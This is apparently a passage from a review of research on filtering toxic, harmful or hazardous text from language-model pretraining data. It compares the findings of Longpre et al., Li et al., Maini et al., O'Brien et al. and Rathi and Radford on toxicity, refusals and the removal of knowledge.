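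The evidence on toxic output is weaker. Much of the 6.2% fall when books were removed comes from the prompts about gender, race and religion, where the rate dropped from 4.6% to 4.0%, a change within the margin of error. The result for removing OpenWebText2 is hard to interpret because the RealToxicityPrompts openings come from OpenWebText, a similar collection. A model that has never seen such pages may continue those openings differently for reasons other than toxicity.

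### The rise that the authors could not explain

The inverse quality filter, which removed the text most like Wikipedia and books, also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%. Longpre and colleagues conclude only that a single measure of quality cannot account for this increase.

The choice of baseline explains part of the rise. Using the unfiltered scores from the toxicity experiments instead shrinks the increase from 7–11% to about 3–6% for the ordinary filters, and from 9.7% to about 4% for the inverse filter. The baseline doesn't explain the increase on harmless prompts, where the unfiltered model had a 41.8% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in both sets of results, compared with 44.0% to 46.0% for the five filtered models.

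Having less text is unlikely to have caused the change in toxic output. Removing legal texts, code, or biomedical or academic papers shrank the Pile by 9% to 19% but hardly changed toxic output.

A better explanation is that each filter removes a different kind of harmless text. The ordinary filter discards advertisements and repetitive pages but keeps novels and war reporting, while the inverse filter discards encyclopedic prose but keeps adult pages and forums. In both cases, toxic text could make up a larger share of what is left. Consistent with this, removing Wikipedia raised the chance of a toxic continuation on harmless prompts from 45.4% to 49.4%, though that is a large effect for 2% of the text and comes from one run. Measuring the toxicity of C4 at each level of quality would be an easy way to check the explanation, but the paper does not report those measurements.

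### Two routes to better identification

Models trained with the inverse toxicity filter, which Longpre and colleagues recommend for moderation models, were not clearly better at identifying toxicity than models trained with the strictest quality filter. The table compares the two and includes both sets of scores for unfiltered C4.

| Measure | Unfiltered C4 | Quality filter, T = 0.7 | Inverse toxicity filter |
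|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 46% | 92% |
| Social Bias Frames | 91.2 / 93.1 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| Toxigen | 91.1 / 91.0 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| DynaHate, round 3 | 89.0 / 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 84.2 / 83.5 | 86.6 | 85.7 |
| Mean identification score | 88.9 / 88.8 | 90.3 | 90.1 |
| Toxic generation, toxic prompts | 84.6% / 84.1% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| Toxic generation, harmless prompts | 41.8% / 41.8% | 44.7% | 49.6% |
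| Toxic generation, identity prompts | 3.9% / 3.4% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Change in question answering | 0 | +0.7% | +1.7% |

The means differ by 0.2 points, well within the range of chance, so a model can get better at identifying toxicity without a filter that selects for it. About nine tenths of the quality filter's reported gain comes from DynaHate, the dataset on which heavy toxicity filtering did the most damage, so the quality filter also helps mainly on hard cases.

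For a moderation tool that only classifies text, the inverse toxicity filter has the advantage of keeping twice as much text as the quality filter, and the model trained on that text scored higher on average at question answering. For a model that also writes, the quality filter is the safer choice. Longpre et al. did not test the two filters together.

Parmar and colleagues tried a different combination, selecting text that is both high in quality and low in toxicity. Their method picked web documents whose word patterns matched a set of target texts. With targets that met both criteria, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 55.63% on general benchmarks, compared with 55.35% when the targets were Wikipedia and books and 54.90% without selection. The differences are small, but selecting for low toxicity did not reduce the model's accuracy here. The benchmarks test language understanding, knowledge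 and reasoning, so they don't show whether the model also wrote less toxic text or became worse at recognising it.

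## How later work used and tested the result

Researchers usually cite Longpre and colleagues for the harm that toxicity filtering does, and seldom mention the study's limits. In their survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) write that toxicity filtering lowers the risk of toxic output but weakens generalization and toxicity identification. They describe the direction of these effects correctly, but they don't report their size or mention that having less training text may explain part of the loss. They do mention the reduction in data when discussing quality filtering, which they describe as usually beneficial, but they omit the rise in toxic output that came with it.

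*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a comparison of filters for harmful text, cites only the finding that toxicity filtering made models worse at classifying toxicity, and describes it as a correlation. That understates the result, because Longpre's team changed the filter and kept the training settings fixed.

Two other papers cite the study for findings it does not contain. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) cites it to show that filters remove high-quality text, which it supports, but also to show that Perspective is more accurate than word lists. The study could not have measured accuracy because it had no ground truth for toxicity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites it at one point for the claim that removing undesired text can make correct refusals harder to train, but the study did not measure refusals.

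*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* also repeats the losses without the caveat about a shortage of text, but Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard designed their own experiment to avoid that problem. The omission matters little, because the shortage was probably not the main cause of the losses.

Parmar and colleagues say that studies like Longpre et al.'s are too narrow because they cover few snapshots of Common Crawl and only two attributes of the text, toxicity and quality. That criticism is fair for the filtering experiments on C4, which comes from a single snapshot, but Longpre's team also examined the age and sources of training text.

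Parmar's team added labels for subject and document type to those for quality and toxicity, and used all four to decide how often a model should see each kind of text. With a 2-billion-parameter model and five snapshots, weighting by quality raised average benchmark accuracy from 56.8% to as much as 57.9%, and weighting by subject raised it to 57.5%. Weighting by toxicity lowered it to 55.0% or 53.6%, depending on how the team grouped the documents. This method changes the proportions of the text without deleting any particular part, so it doesn't directly test a toxicity filter.

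### What developers disclose

Developers have published little showing whether the result changed their practice. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they judged the outcome.

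According to Arnett and colleagues, Meta excluded blacklisted web addresses from the training text for Llama 3, and the developers of Dolma, an open text collection, used classifiers to filter hateful and sexually explicit text. For PaLM 2, Google used Perspective to add control tokens to part of the training text. These markers, which a model can learn to associate with toxicity, are much like the labels that Prabhumoye and colleagues tested.

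PleIAs, the Paris company where most of Arnett's team worked, builds training collections from public-domain books and newspapers, many of them from the 18th and 19th centuries. It keeps some toxic text because such sources are scarce and it wants to preserve their historical character. Its classifier, Celadon, scores each passage from 0 to 3 on violence and on four kinds of discrimination. A language model rewrites passages with a total of 7 or more. Passages with a total of 4 to 6, or with a 3 in one category and 0 in the rest, get a content warning, and the others stay as they are.

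Arnett's team consider filtering too much almost as harmful to their work as filtering too little. They evaluated only the classifier and did not train a language model on the treated text, so it is unclear how well the warnings and rewriting work.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

The closest follow-up is the Harvard experiment, in which Li's team added toxic text to a clean collection rather than removing it from a mixed one, as Longpre's team had. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in five-point steps and trained each version twice with different random seeds.

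Every model was trained on the same amount of clean text, so a shortage of clean text cannot explain the differences. But adding toxic text raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with more toxic text also had up to 28% more training.

Li's team found that toxicity detection on Toxigen improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose, in line with Longpre's finding, though their paper shows these scores only as a graph. The team put four worked examples in the prompt and asked for yes-or-no answers, so their result suggests the effect is not limited to finetuned models. Longer training may account for some of the improvement, since the team reported a comparison at equal training length only for general knowledge.

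That comparison used MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy rose steadily from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% when 4chan text made up a fifth of the data, then fell to 31.4% at a quarter.

The gain is small, and the average on eight other benchmarks, mostly of science and common sense, stayed at 51% or 52%. The experiment gives little support to the idea that toxic text helps with question answering, but it doesn't refute it, because forum posts are a poor substitute for the long, well-written documents that a toxicity filter removes from C4.

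### Why more toxic text might make a model easier to control

Li's team explain the benefit by the way a network stores concepts. A model represents more concepts than its internal activations have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts must overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. The team define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

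E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i,

where v_i is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of concept i. A value of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means that two concepts lie along the same line. If a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may lie close to the direction for something harmless, such as medical terms. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then also disturb what it writes about medicine.

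The team tested the idea on a toy transformer with 12 features and four dimensions. For these numbers, the largest overlap cannot be smaller than

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43.

The features had an average entanglement of about 0.8. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, but its entanglement fell towards their average as the team added more examples of it.

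The evidence for Olmo-1B is less direct. The team trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to separate toxic from harmless Toxigen texts using the activations of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Average probe accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more heads reached high accuracy. The interval comes from comparing heads within two models, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

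### Whether later measures work better

Li's team also tested Longpre's advice to curb toxic output after pretraining. Their main method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised finetuning on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

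The table compares the model trained only on C4 ("clean") with the model whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is Perspective's score from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means the intervention made those predictions worse.

| Method | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
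|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

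The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model without any intervention, but less toxic with every intervention. Steering worked best with 10% 4chan text. With more, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the steered clean model.

Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity scores but multiplied the 4chan model's perplexity by about 1.8. A fairer comparison uses models with similar loss, such as the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85) and the clean model under strong steering (2.88). On Toxigen, the 4chan model is still far less toxic, at 8.2 against 19.8. On RealToxicityPrompts, its advantage disappears, at 14.3 against 13.3. The benefit may look larger on Toxigen because the team also used Toxigen texts for its probes.

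The DPO results are better support for Longpre's advice. Toxicity fell sharply on both sets of prompts with almost no extra loss, and developers commonly use this kind of preference training. Even so, Li's team trained on about a ninth as much text as Longpre's did, and the team's clean baseline had already been filtered for toxic text. Developers who filter web text also don't face a choice between no 4chan data and 10% 4chan data.

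Li's team also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests with the 4chan model and 46% with the clean model. The difference is 15 requests and could be due to chance.

### Refusing harmful requests

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) considered other harmful text as well as toxic text, and tested whether models refuse dangerous requests rather than whether they recognise toxicity. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it, and then trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Even harmless finetuning can weaken a model's refusals, so they next finetuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

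A model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of the requests, and one pretrained only on text with a score of 0 complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never trained on unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. However, the difference is only five points, and keeping only the safest text also changes the mix of subjects. A control model trained on a random selection of the same size would have helped separate these effects.

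The rest of the experiment complicates the case for leaving harmful text in. When the team rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to put it in an educational context and added the rewritten versions, compliance fell to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests based on the worst text lowered it to 25.1%, and adding articles explaining why such requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0%. All three figures are lower than the one for raw web text. Even if training data needs to cover harmful subjects, it doesn't seem to need the original wording.

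Labelling unsafe passages also helped. The team inserted a special marker into them during pretraining, then steered the model away from text likely to produce the marker. Compliance fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the marker only during finetuning.

### Why filtering works better on knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues had much more success with filtering, but they were removing knowledge of biological threats, not toxicity. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. They repeated a little text when training the filtered models so that all models had the same amount of training.

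The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged possible answers to questions about the removed subject one at a time. Their general abilities showed no noticeable loss. They resisted relearning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. They could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

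O'Brien's team asked why this worked when filtering had done so little for refusals and toxicity. They tested some of Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful finetuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model can learn a precise, specialist fact only from the few documents that contain it. A propensity, such as writing insults or going along with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge, so they think a model can pick it up from all sorts of text.

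They present this as speculation, and no experiment has varied the kind of content while keeping the filter and the tests the same. It fits Longpre's results, in which models still produced a good deal of toxic output even after the strictest filtering. Another possible reason is that specialist vocabulary is easier to find than abuse. A list of technical terms catches most documents on a technical subject, while a toxicity classifier misses subtle hostility and flags harmless mentions of minorities.

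### Filtering single words and recognising what is missing

Rathi and Radford tested whether models could recognise text on a subject filtered out of their training data, which O'Brien's team had not done. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared two ways of filtering. One discards whole documents, while the other filters only the medical tokens within a document, either by replacing them with a placeholder or by leaving them visible but not training the model to predict them.

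For any given loss of ability on medical text, models with 521 million parameters kept more of their ability on biology, the neighbouring subject that Rathi and Radford wanted to preserve, under token filtering than under document filtering. The effect on medicine also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the medical performance of a model trained with placeholders, and about 1/30 to match one trained with document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

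Probes on the filtered models distinguished medical text from other text only slightly less accurately than probes on the unfiltered one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

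This seems to contradict Longpre et al.'s finding that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data makes a model worse at identifying toxicity, but Rathi and Radford argue that the tasks differ. A model that has never trained on medical vocabulary can recognize a medical question because the words are unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words and is toxic because of how they are combined.

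They supported this by testing whether probes could separate two branches of medicine, neurology and infectious disease. Here the filtered models did perform poorly, because both branches were unfamiliar to them. This resembles Longpre et al.'s results, where heavy filtering reduced performance most on the hard cases in DynaHate.

Rathi and Radford expect token filtering to work for vaguer traits too, such as a model's character, but their own explanation gives reason for caution about toxicity. A token filter can remove "catheter" without losing much else. An insult made of everyday words is harder to remove, because the filter would have to take the whole sentence into account and the model would still learn those words from other text.
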